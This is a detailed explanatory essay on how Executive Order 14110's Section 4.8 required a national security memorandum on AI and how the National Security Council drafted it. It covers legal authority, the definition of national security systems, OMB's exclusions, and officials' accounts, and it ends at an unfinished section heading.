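# How Executive Order 14110 Required a National Security Memorandum on AI, and How It Was Drafted

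## Executive orders, national security memoranda and the staff who write them

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main directive to the US government on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. In Section 4.8 of *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), he gave two senior members of the White House staff 270 days to produce a proposed national security memorandum on AI, covering its use in military and intelligence work. Biden signed the finished memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and issued his own memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, in June 2026.

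The order and the memorandum are both written instructions from a president to the executive branch, and formally they carry the same authority. They differ in who drafts them, who receives them and whether the public ever reads them.

### Two kinds of directive

An executive order is a numbered instruction that the President signs and usually addresses to federal departments and agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. But hardly anyone disputes the power. George Washington used it to ask the heads of his departments to report on their affairs, and later presidents have used it for purposes ranging from ending racial discrimination in the armed forces to asking agencies to examine their customer service.

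A national security memorandum is a presidential directive on defence, intelligence, foreign policy or a related subject, which the President prepares through the National Security Council (NSC) and sends to a list of officials. Bellinger (2021), a former legal adviser to the NSC, writes in *National Security Memorandum 2* that every president since Truman has issued a series of national security directives, some secret and some public. The name changes with the administration. Recent Republican presidents have favoured titles that begin with "National Security", and Democrats titles that begin with "Presidential". Biden, however, chose "National Security Memorandum" (NSM), although the first in his series went out as a "National Security Directive" and the White House renamed it a few days later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"*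 quotes the passage in which Biden retired Trump's label, "National Security Presidential Memoranda" (NSPM). Trump brought that label back in his second term, so NSM-25 and NSPM-11 are the same type of document under two names.

*Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that a directive can have the same legal effect as an executive order. The White House counsel had raised the question that January. The office replied that legal effect depends on the substance of the President's decision, not the document's heading, and cited its predecessors' 1945 view that a letter from President Roosevelt on strategic materials had the force of law. It added that both types of document remain in effect under a new president until they expire by their own terms or a president acts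 to change them. The opinion is barely a page long and comes from the executive branch's own lawyers, so it is not equivalent to a court ruling. But Richards repeated its conclusion two decades later without objection, and it is the working rule inside the government.

Richards mentions two qualifications. Some statutes give the President a power only if he uses a particular instrument. Immigration law, for instance, lets him suspend the entry of foreign nationals "by proclamation". And the old Supreme Court language requiring courts to give effect to presidential directives applies to those the President has made public, so a secret directive's standing in court is less certain.

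The larger limit is that a president has no general authority over private companies or citizens. He can direct agencies, within what the law allows them to do, because they work for him. Any directive with legal effect must rest on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, and for ordinary commercial activity that nearly always means a statute. This applies whether the document is called an order or a memorandum.

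Executive Order 14110 relied on two statutes to make some of its provisions binding on private companies. Under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the government. Until the department set a better threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate set of rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

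### Publication and secrecy

The first practical difference is publication. Federal law requires the government to print executive orders in the Federal Register, its daily official journal, unless they lack general applicability and legal effect or bind only federal agencies and their staff. In practice, most orders appear there. Executive Order 14110 reached the Register's office the morning after Biden signed it and appeared in print on 1 November 2023. Richards explains that other presidential memoranda go into the Register only when the President decides that they have general applicability and legal effect.

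The publication of a national security memorandum is largely the President's choice. Trump had his 2017 directive on the NSC, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council* (2017), printed in the Federal Register, as executive orders are. Biden's 2021 equivalent appears in a White House list of statements and releases under the date he signed it. Biden's memorandum on international terrorism, by contrast, was classified, and the copy the White House released carries an original declassification date of 31 December 2047. NSC officials made parts of it public in June 2023, with other passages still blacked out. A memorandum can also have a public body and a secret annex, and readers can infer little from the existence of one memorandum about what else a president has signed.

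Secret directives are hard to trace even for specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) quotes an expert who says that the White House may circulate a directive selectively, and that the NSC staff keep the copies in their own files "and, God knows, if anywhere else!"

The two documents also open differently. An executive order begins with the President's claim of authority under the Constitution and the laws and is directed at the government at large, while a national security memorandum begins with a list of the officials who have to carry it out. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), which Biden signed six months before the one on AI, is addressed first to the Vice President, then to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and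 other officials.

Executive orders and national security memoranda are also drafted differently. President Kennedy set the procedure for executive orders in 1962. A draft goes first to the White House budget office, now called the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which circulates it to interested agencies. The Attorney General then reviews its form and legality, a job that the Office of Legal Counsel does in practice. The Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors before it goes to the President. An order commonly goes through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments, and presidents seldom take part before the end. Presidents have skipped steps without legal consequence. Kennedy's rules do not apply to memoranda, and those on national security are drafted through the NSC.

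### The National Security Council and its committees

Congress created the NSC in the National Security Act of 1947, after the Second World War had shown that the diplomatic and military departments badly needed a regular way to coordinate. Its statutory members today are the President, the Vice President and the Secretaries of State, Defense, the Treasury and Energy. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Director of National Intelligence advise it. Presidents can add other members. Bellinger notes that Biden's additions included the director of the White House science office, whom no earlier president had made a regular member.

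The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) distinguishes three meanings of "NSC": the council of senior officials, the White House staff who support it, and the process by which the White House settles questions between agencies. When a newspaper reports that "the NSC" wrote something, it almost always means the staff. Many staff members are on loan from the Pentagon, the State Department or the intelligence agencies. In 2016 Congress capped the number working on policy at 200.

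Biden set up his version of the process on 4 February 2021 in National Security Memorandum 2, or NSM-2. The structure was close to that of the presidents before him, and a policy paper normally climbs it from the bottom:

1. An interagency policy committee does the daily work on a subject. Its members are officials of about assistant secretary rank from the departments concerned, and someone from the NSC staff takes the chair.
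2. The Deputies Committee brings together the second-ranking officials of those departments. The deputy national security adviser convenes it.
3. The Principals Committee consists of the heads of the departments, under the national security adviser.
4. The President chairs the full council, and the decision is his. The council only gives advice.

A committee can settle a question itself where appropriate, which should leave the harder disagreements for the level above. The President may sign a paper without holding a full council meeting on it. NSM-2 also made the NSC's legal adviser a member of the Deputies Committee, so a lawyer is involved well before a text reaches the President. Bellinger worried about the size of meetings under this design. If every member and invited official attended, there would be more than 20 people in the room, and over 40 if each brought a colleague.

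Biden used the NSM-2 process to carry out policy as well as to write it. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Countering Biological Threats* (2022), he put the national security adviser in charge of coordinating biodefence policy through that process. Trump replaced the system in January 2025, in a White House memorandum (2025) that overrides all earlier directives on how the NSC is organised.

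Congress sees little of this process. It funds the NSC, but the Senate does not confirm the national security adviser, and NSC officials rarely testify about the substance of policy. Critics have argued for years that the adviser should face confirmation and appear before congressional committees like other senior officials. Defenders respond that a president is entitled to confidential advice from his own staff. Under the current arrangement, a document can pass through every NSC committee and leave almost no public record of who argued for what.

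### Sullivan, Reed and the order in outline

Section 4.8 assigned two officials to oversee the AI memorandum. One was the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, the formal title of the national security adviser, a post Jake Sullivan held from 2021 to 2025. He led the NSC staff and convened the Principals Committee, so any national security memorandum would have gone through him anyway.

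The second office belonged to Bruce Reed, the Assistant to the President and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy. His job covered policy in general, and the order made him the central figure for AI across the government. Section 12 created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work and made Reed its chair. Its 28 other listed members ranged from the Secretary of Agriculture to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and included Sullivan. Reed also had to convene a task force on hiring AI specialists. The order does not explain why Biden paired the two offices, but the pairing makes sense because Sullivan ran the system that produces security directives and Reed was responsible for coordinating the rest of the government's AI policy.

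The order runs to 39 pages in the official compilation of presidential documents. It sets out eight principles, on matters such as safety, competition, workers, civil rights and privacy, and then assigns tasks, most with a deadline counted from the date of signature. The board of a federal technology fund had 30 days to consider giving priority to AI projects. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty on AI developers, and the National Science Foundation had 540 days to establish four new research institutes. Other tasks dealt with visas for researchers, patents, veterans' health care, the screening of synthetic DNA and the electricity grid. Three months after the signing, Reed convened the AI Council, and the White House announced that agencies had reported finishing every 90-day task. The agencies were reporting on their own work, and some of the tasks were modest.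 For example, Commerce completed its task on cloud companies by proposing a rule.

The deadlines were instructions from a president to his subordinates, backed only by his authority. The order's closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an outsider could not use it to sue an agency or White House office that missed a deadline.

### What counts as a national security system

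One technical term decides which AI systems fell under the order's rules for ordinary government use and which Biden left to the memorandum. The order takes its definition of a "national security system" from section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code. It is an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, uses or operates, and that meets at least one of these tests:

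- its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities;
- it involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- it involves the command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions; or
- procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

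Congress exempted routine business software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems, from the fifth test. The definition therefore depends on what a system does and how secret it is, rather than on which agency runs it. A classified network at a civilian department is covered, but an unclassified program that pays soldiers normally would not be, even though the Pentagon runs it.

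Section 10.1 of the order required OMB to write guidance for agencies on their use of AI. The section's last paragraph exempts AI "when it is used as a component of a national security system" and leaves it to the proposed memorandum. A Pentagon office could therefore have to follow OMB's guidance for one AI tool and wait for the memorandum's rules on another.

Biden had divided a subject this way before. His cybersecurity order of May 2021 also exempted national security systems and promised a separate memorandum for them, but it required the memorandum's requirements to match or exceed those for civilian systems. The paragraph in the AI order contains no such minimum. Biden signed the cybersecurity memorandum in January 2022, eight months after the order that promised it. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that it gave the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies guidelines on encryption,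 cloud technology and multifactor authentication.

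## What Section 4.8 required, clause by clause

Section 4.8 is under 300 words long but had to fill a large gap. Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI did not cover national security systems, and neither did several of his other instructions.

### The systems outside the general rules

Most of the rules come from OMB's guidance under Section 10.1. Under paragraph (i) of that section, the guidance "shall not apply to AI" in a national security system, "which shall be addressed by the proposed National Security Memorandum". The exemption covers the "initial means, instructions, and guidance" under Section 10.1. The phrase "initial means" probably comes from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute on which OMB partly relied, and does not imply that later guidance might apply to these systems.

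The order makes similar exceptions elsewhere. Biden excluded national security systems from the work of the interagency AI council that OMB chaired, although the Director of National Intelligence had a seat on it. The Commerce Department had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but not for AI in national security systems. OMB's review of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers left out data used for national security. One of the State Department's diplomatic tasks applied only "outside of military and intelligence areas".

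The order assigned tasks to the security agencies. The Defense Department, for example, had to try out AI tools that find and fix software flaws in national security systems, and to recommend ways to overcome its difficulties in hiring foreign specialists. But Biden left rules on how these agencies could use AI themselves out of the order.

OMB carried the exclusion into its guidance. Two days after Biden signed the order, OMB (2023) published a draft, which stated that it did not cover AI in national security systems. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024. Young (2024) kept the sentence almost word for word and added a footnote explaining that other policies govern such systems. The footnote cited Section 4.8 as its first example, although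 the memorandum that section required did not yet exist. The other examples were policies that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already had.

Members of the public had objected to the exclusion in some of the 208 written submissions OMB received on the draft guidance. Some argued that the legal definition of a national security system is so broad that an agency could exempt a tool with only a trivial security purpose. They were particularly worried about AI in law enforcement and immigration. Others asked what would happen to a system with both security and ordinary functions, or opposed any special treatment for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

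In its published reply to these comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), OMB rejected the proposed changes, relying mainly on Section 10.1(i). It added that Congress had excluded the intelligence agencies from the Advancing American AI Act, and that an agency cannot lightly label something a national security system, because federal law limits the grounds for doing so and the label brings strict cybersecurity rules.

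This answer explained well what OMB could do, since OMB cannot overrule the President, but it explained less well why the line was drawn where it was. The statutory limits OMB listed concern the intelligence agencies and, for one inventory requirement, the Defense Department. They do not match the boundary Biden himself chose, which was national security systems. When the guidance came out, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, complained that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" its protections.

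### Purpose, overseers and the 270 days

Section 4.8 opens with its purpose, "a coordinated executive branch approach to managing AI's security risks", which mentions only risks. Benefits first appear three sentences later, and part (a) concerns the "continued adoption" of AI.

A year later, a senior official shifted the emphasis further. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), the day before the memorandum's release, the official told reporters that Biden had ordered it to "maintain our edge over rivals" while building effective safeguards. Section 4.8 contains nothing about an edge, although part (b) deals with adversaries. The official was introducing the finished memorandum and may have attributed its contents to the original instruction.

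Sullivan and Reed had to "oversee an interagency process". Biden did not tell them to write the text themselves, and he did not specify which agencies would take part. He was more specific elsewhere in the order, such as when he required the White House science director to consult eight named officials about a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. Section 4.8 does not mention the NSC or its committees either, although with the national security adviser in charge there was little doubt that the process would go through them.

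Accounts differ on who was to oversee the memorandum. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) reprints a White House summary that gave the job to the NSC and the "White House Chief of Staff", who was Jeff Zients. The order, which is the binding text, instead names Reed's post, the deputy chief of staff for policy. The mistake, if it was one, is understandable, because Biden and Zients had together put Reed in charge of the administration's AI strategy, according to a news profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The law firm Covington, in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), described the people responsible as White House national security officials, which fits Sullivan but not Reed.

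The 270 days ran to 26 July 2024. The deadline's wording is a little soft, because Sullivan and Reed had to oversee a process "with the purpose of" developing and submitting a proposal by then, while most other officials had to finish their task within a set number of days. Probably nobody in the White House read the wording that closely.

OMB took the full 150 days it had to issue the civilian guidance, so the people drafting the memorandum had the finished civilian rules for the last four months of their own period. The Pentagon's report to Sullivan on its trial of AI for finding software flaws was due the same day as the proposed memorandum, too late to help the drafters much unless it came early.

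### Scope, existing policies and recipients

The memorandum had to cover the governance of AI in national security systems "or for military and intelligence purposes". The second half of that phrase is broader than the exclusion in Section 10.1. For example, an unclassified program that schedules aircraft repairs might well count as routine logistics software, outside the legal definition of a national security system, but the Air Force would still be using it for a military purpose. OMB's guidance would apply to it, and the memorandum could too. Biden did not define a military purpose or say which rules would prevail. The extra words probably add little for the intelligence agencies, because any system whose function involves intelligence activities already counts as a national security system.

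Even where OMB's guidance did apply, the security agencies had lighter duties than other agencies. Young excused the Defense Department and the intelligence community from listing each use of AI in an annual inventory. The Defense Department instead had to release yearly totals, including the number of uses that affected rights or safety.

The memorandum also had to "take into account current efforts to govern" AI for national security systems. This required the drafters only to consider the policies that defence and intelligence agencies already had, which they could then adopt, amend or set aside. Biden named none of these policies. Departments that wanted to keep their own rules and reformers who wanted to build on them could both cite the sentence in support.

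Next, the memorandum had to "outline actions" for the Defense Department, the State Department, "other relevant agencies" and the intelligence community. The drafters could decide how many actions to include, when they were due and which other agencies were relevant. Section 4.8 does not name the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, or Homeland Security or Commerce, although all three had major tasks elsewhere in the order. This sentence names the State Department, but neither of the lettered parts that follow does. One plausible reason for including it is that the order gave American diplomats little else to do about military AI.

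### Part (a): adoption and safeguards

Part (a) required the memorandum to give the security agencies guidance on the "continued adoption of AI capabilities". The word "continued" implies that adoption was already under way and should go on.

The guidance also had to direct "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices". The order does not define assurance, but the term usually means collecting evidence, through testing and review, that a system works as intended. The words "directing" and "specific" are fairly demanding. Agencies needed practices they could follow, so a statement that AI should be fair and accountable would not have been enough. The order otherwise gave the drafters much more freedom than it gave OMB.

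| | OMB guidance, under Section 10.1 | Proposed memorandum, under Section 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 150 days | 270 days |
| Risk practices named in the order | Public consultation, checks on data quality, work against discrimination, notice to the public, continuous monitoring, human review and remedies | None |
| List of uses presumed to affect rights or safety | Required | Not mentioned |
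| Senior AI official at each agency | Required | Not mentioned |
| Public reporting on compliance | Required | Not mentioned |
| Later updates | Required periodically | Not mentioned |

Biden asked for the items in the left-hand column only "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so they were less strict than they look. Still, OMB had a checklist that anyone could compare with its guidance, and Sullivan and Reed had no equivalent.

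The safeguards had to cover uses of AI that "may affect" people's rights or safety, a low threshold because a possible effect is enough. When OMB answered critics of its own guidance, it left this condition out. It quoted Section 4.8 as calling for specific practices "for national security uses of AI" and ended the quotation there. A commenter reading the reply would have expected safeguards for every such use, but the order required them only for uses that might affect the rights or safety of certain people.

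Those people were "United States persons and, in appropriate contexts, non-United States persons". The order defines 33 terms, but not "United States person". In intelligence law, the term usually covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain American companies and associations. Under that definition, a foreign student in Ohio and a villager living under a military drone's flight path are both non-US persons. Biden required safeguards for them only in contexts that someone judged appropriate.

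The order did not explain which contexts were "appropriate" for protecting foreigners, or who would decide. Drafters could have complied by protecting only foreigners on American soil or citizens of close allies, or by protecting all foreigners except where a safeguard would defeat the operation. Some qualification was probably unavoidable, because armed forces use AI partly to harm enemies, and a rule protecting the safety of everyone a weapon might affect would make little sense. But Section 4.8 covers rights as well as safety, and surveillance as well as weapons, so the qualification is much wider than the problem of enemy soldiers would justify.

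OMB drew no such distinction for civilian AI. One commenter asked it to state expressly that M-24-10 protects all persons in the United States, regardless of citizenship or immigration status. OMB declined, saying that the guidance regulates how agencies use AI and deliberately does not define its scope by who is affected. The foreign student in Ohio could therefore benefit from OMB's mandatory practices when an agency used an ordinary civilian tool. If the agency ran the same tool as part of a national security system, the student's protection would depend on the words "in appropriate contexts".

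### Part (b): foreign uses of AI

Part (b) concerns how other countries and groups might use AI. The memorandum had to "direct continued actions" against uses that threaten the "capabilities or objectives" of the Defense Department or the intelligence community, or that otherwise put the security of the United States, its allies or its partners at risk. The second category covers almost any security concern. Biden did not name China or any other country, and "other foreign actors" is broad enough to include companies, terrorist groups and criminals.

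Biden did not name any measures in part (b) either. Controls on chip exports, better security at American AI laboratories and more spying on foreign AI programmes would all have fitted the description, but Section 4.8 required none of them. The actions had to be "appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which left the choice to the drafters. Part (a) called for specific practices, but almost any serious set of measures against foreign threats would probably have satisfied part (b).

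Part (b) is limited mainly by the word "foreign", so it would not cover an American who used AI to design a pathogen. Biden dealt with that danger in other parts of the order, including the reporting duties for AI developers and the screening of synthetic DNA.

### What Biden did not require

Section 4.8 required Sullivan and Reed to submit a "proposed" memorandum, and submitting it fulfilled their obligation. Biden could then sign it, send it back or leave it unsigned, and he set no deadline for his decision.

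Section 10.1 excluded AI in national security systems from OMB's guidance and left it to the proposed memorandum. If Biden had never signed the memorandum, the exclusion would still have applied, and agencies would have had to rely on existing law and their own policies for those systems.

Section 4.8 also does not address publication, and it does not require an unclassified summary or a report to Congress. Biden could have kept the whole memorandum secret without departing from it. Other sections of the order did require public documents. The Treasury Secretary had to issue a "public report" on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and the President's council of science advisers had to make its report on AI in research publicly available.

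Biden also did not require public consultation on the memorandum, although he did require it for a report under Section 4.6, which deals with powerful AI models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. The Commerce Department had 270 days to send Biden a report on the benefits and risks of such models, the same deadline and recipient as for the memorandum. But the department first had to hold a public consultation with companies, academics, civil society groups and others. It had to ask about the risks of people altering the models, the benefits for research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures, and the report had to draw on the answers. Section 4.6 did not require the report to be published or oblige Biden to act on it, so consultation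 was the main difference between the two tasks.

Secrecy probably explains the lack of consultation, since the government could not openly discuss what it knew about an adversary's AI programmes. But this is a better reason for consulting nobody about part (b) than about part (a). Outsiders do not need classified information to discuss how agencies should protect people's rights when using AI, and some of those who wrote to OMB were already discussing it.

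In Section 2 of the order, Biden gave agencies a weaker, general instruction to take into account, "as feasible", the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and allies when they carried out the order's tasks. The order's definition of "agency", borrowed from federal law, includes the Executive Office of the President, so the instruction arguably applied to White House staff too. It did not require a public process. The order did not prevent Sullivan and Reed from inviting comments, and OMB had published its draft for comment although Section 10.1 did not require it.

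### The origin of the clause

No known draft or official account shows who proposed Section 4.8 or how its wording changed before Biden signed the order. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) described a leaked 111-page draft of the order dated 23 October 2023, a week before the signing. The story, which also ran as the South China Morning Post's *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models*, led with the reporting duties for AI companies and the government's power as a customer. Four days after the signing, Landers and Barr's *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023) reported aides' statements that the former president had worked on the administration's AI policy, which is evidence about the order as a whole rather than Section 4.8. Officials on the October 2024 press call explained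 the memorandum's purpose but did not say whose idea it had been.

The best available clue to why Section 4.8 exists is Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021, which divided its subject in the same way. The staff who wrote the AI order could have copied that arrangement. But this wouldn't explain the phrase "in appropriate contexts", or why they dropped the earlier order's minimum standard for security systems.

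## How the National Security Council ran the drafting

Nearly everything public about the drafting of the memorandum comes from the people who ran it. They gave their fullest account on 24 June 2024, about a month before the proposal was due. Ellen Nakashima, a national security reporter at the Washington Post, interviewed Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy, and Tarun Chhabra, its senior director for technology and national security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* contains an uncorrected transcript. Bitar and Chhabra described what they were trying to write while the work was still under way, whereas officials who spoke after the signing had a finished memorandum to defend.

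### The people in charge

Bitar's job covered many of the agencies that would have to use AI, including the Pentagon and the spy agencies, while Chhabra's covered the technology. They divided the conversation with Nakashima in roughly the same way. Bitar explained which agencies the memorandum would reach and what kind of rules it might contain. When Nakashima asked about experiments, Bitar turned to Chhabra to explain what was different about frontier models. Bitar said he had not expected to do so much technology policy when he joined the administration.

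Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, also worked on the memorandum. On 19 June he said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024), "We're working right now on the National Security Memorandum." Buchanan had been a director on the NSC staff before moving to the office of the White House chief of staff. Because he had worked on both Sullivan's side and Reed's, he was probably an important link between them.

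Reed's own part in the drafting is unclear. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan credited Sullivan, Reed and the President with giving his team "top cover at every turn". He was talking about his White House years in general, and political support doesn't show that Reed edited the text.

Buchanan said the memorandum "was written by the same people" as the order, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a December 2024 conference held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He was disagreeing with a panellist who thought the two documents read like the work of different administrations. Buchanan attributed the apparent tension to a disagreement about whether safety slows a technology down, and he thought safety speeds it up.

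He did not say who the "same people" were. In the ChinaTalk interview, he named Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself as the early advocates of the 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Chhabra later worked on the memorandum, and others in the group may have too, but this was not a list of the people who drafted it.

Sullivan gave his account in August 2025, seven months after leaving office, in a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said he had met the heads of all the leading AI laboratories, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical of AI, and that early demonstrations of the technology had made an impression on him. He then brought together "the entire national security enterprise" and asked what it was doing to adopt AI. He remembered the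 answer being that America led in building the best systems but was "behind the curve" in using them for national security.

This account is retrospective, and it emphasizes slow adoption more than Section 4.8 did. But Chhabra had said something similar while the work was under way. He told Nakashima that the White House had a duty to press agencies on the new models, and that this was "kind of the direction from the national security advisor".

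In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan 2024), his speech on the day of the release, Sullivan said he had met civil society advocates, among others, over four years. He did not say that any of the people he met had seen a draft, so these meetings should not be taken as consultation on the text. Civil liberties groups put their own requests in a letter. Companies may have asked for such a memorandum. In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja 2024), Gavoor, a law professor who attended the speech, reported that Sullivan had described significant parts of the private sector as wanting one.

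Chhabra later joined one of those companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agenda for *America's AI Challenge*, a Hudson Institute conference on AI and national security, lists him as the company's head of national security.

### The agencies in the "small group"

When Nakashima asked who the memorandum would apply to, Bitar listed the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, parts of Homeland Security, the Justice Department and the FBI, the State Department, and smaller agencies with a national security mission. He later said the range ran from the Defense Department to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which then managed much of America's foreign aid.

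Officials called the drafting group a "small group," but so many agencies were taking part that Bitar described it as "the largest small group you can imagine."

In NSC usage, a small group is normally a meeting to which the chair invites only the officials who are needed, usually because the subject is sensitive or because a full committee would be slow. It is not a separate level in the hierarchy that Biden set out in NSM-2, since deputies, heads of departments or more junior staff can all meet as a small group. Bitar did not say at which level this one met. The name suggests that the NSC staff set up a special body for the memorandum and meant to keep it manageable, but it turned out to be fairly unwieldy.

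The National Security Council staff could hardly have limited the drafting to a few agencies. The systems left out of OMB's guidance were scattered across the government, and an agency that expected to receive orders would want to see them before they were issued.

However, Bitar's list mixes the agencies the memorandum would cover with those involved in the process. Nakashima had asked only about the first group, and Bitar answered partly by describing the second. He mentioned USAID to illustrate how different the covered agencies were. USAID staff very likely took part in the drafting, but he did not say so explicitly. In October, Sullivan thanked a narrower group. He named colleagues from the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the NSC, who had put their "blood, sweat, toil, and tears" into the document.

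The finished text's list of recipients also suggests that the drafting involved a wide range of agencies. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) is addressed to officials including the Secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, and Health and Human Services and the American representative to the United Nations, none of whom Bitar had mentioned in June. Being on the list doesn't prove that an official took part in the drafting, but it would be odd for the White House to spend a year writing a document that gives a cabinet department orders without asking for its comments.

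### The lawyers' group

A separate group of lawyers worked alongside the policy officials. On the White House press call of 23 October 2024, a Defense One reporter asked about the dangers of commercial AI tools, which can invent facts and may have been trained on Americans' personal data. One of the two unnamed officials on the call replied that, "parallel to the policy process", a group of lawyers was "working very intensively". The group had to make sure that the government complied with existing law and to deal promptly with new legal questions.

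The official spoke of the group in the present tense on the eve of publication, so it was probably meant to continue after the drafting. It presumably existed during the drafting too, since officials on the call also used "policy process" to describe the year or so of work on the memorandum. They did not say who led the group or which agencies sent lawyers to it. The NSC has its own legal team, traditionally made up mostly of national security lawyers on loan to the White House.

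Such a group might have to consider, for example, whether an intelligence agency that buys a commercial model trained on web pages mentioning millions of Americans counts as collecting information about them. Lawyers wrote most of the rules restricting such collection with databases and intercepted messages in mind. The drafters left some questions of this kind for later. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum told the Defense Department and the intelligence community to examine how they could revise their policies on matters such as privacy and civil liberties to allow effective and responsible use of AI.

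### Disagreements inside the government

No draft of the memorandum is public, and neither are the agencies' comments and objections or any decisions the Deputies and Principals Committees made during the drafting. Neither Bitar and Chhabra in June nor the officials on the October call discussed these things. They did not make clear which office wrote the first version, how often the text went up to senior committees and back, or whether Biden changed anything before he signed.

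More than a dozen agencies were involved, so there must have been arguments, and Buchanan's later remarks suggest what one of them was about. At the CSIS event, he imagined asking Defense Department officials what they thought of "all this AI stuff". They would reply, correctly, that the department had long used AI and had paid for much of the research in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. He thought this was "really good" but "not enough", because the older systems did one narrow task each and the new ones could do many. He made the same point to ChinaTalk a year later, this time about the intelligence community as well.

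Asked in 2025 about attitudes in Washington, Sullivan said there were brilliant people in the Pentagon who understood AI. He then asked himself whether there were cultural, bureaucratic and institutional obstacles in their way, and answered, "Hell yeah, there are."

Both men described the agencies from their positions in the White House, and the agencies might give a different account. A Pentagon official could reasonably have argued that the White House was pursuing a fashionable technology that still produced false information, or that the department's own rules were already good enough. Buchanan acknowledged that he had never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. He also recalled a meeting, apparently on the chip controls, at which someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and told him that the people in the room were dealing with practice.

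### Orders to agencies and help for companies

The drafters decided early to give instructions only to government agencies. Nakashima asked whether the memorandum would also apply to companies that supplied the agencies with AI. Bitar said it was "not direction to the private sector", citing legal limits on what a national security memorandum could do. Buchanan had made a similar point a few days earlier on the Washington AI Network podcast, saying the government had no legal authority to make companies tell the public what data they had used to train their models.

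On the October press call, officials presented the same choice more positively. A reporter pointed out that AI companies' safety commitments were voluntary and asked whether the administration wanted to make them binding. An official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about "making commitments ourselves as a government". That description of the document is fair, but it made a limit on the President's power sound more like a principle.

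The choice left companies with much to gain. Bitar told Nakashima that AI developers were a "significant target" for foreign adversaries and that the drafters wanted to use the government's resources and knowledge to protect them. He mentioned physical security, staff, cyber defences and awareness of foreign spying. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily's *New AI Nat'l Security Memo Coming This Summer, US Officials Say* reported these remarks, but also said that the memorandum could bring more uniform guidance to the agencies "regulating the technology". Bitar had been talking about agencies that use AI in national security work, most of which do not regulate anyone.

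Gavoor saw a further motive. Employees at some technology companies had "got cold feet" about helping the government with certain uses of AI, and he inferred that the drafters had balanced the text so that companies could work with the security agencies without too much of a backlash. His inference is plausible, but he acknowledged that he was an outsider and had first seen the document the day before.

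The Pentagon had reportedly run secret influence campaigns on commercial platforms such as Facebook, whose terms of service mostly forbid fake accounts and other inauthentic behaviour. Nakashima asked whether the memorandum would require agencies to obey those terms. Chhabra answered that AI was a tool, and that the memorandum was not intended to displace existing policy and legal requirements on what agencies do around the world. He added that the administration had acted quickly to curtail the operations that concerned it. He did not say whether an agency had to respect a company's terms of service. His answer showed that the drafters saw their job as writing rules about how agencies use AI, and left the question of whether an agency should run an operation to other policies.

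### Common rules for very different agencies

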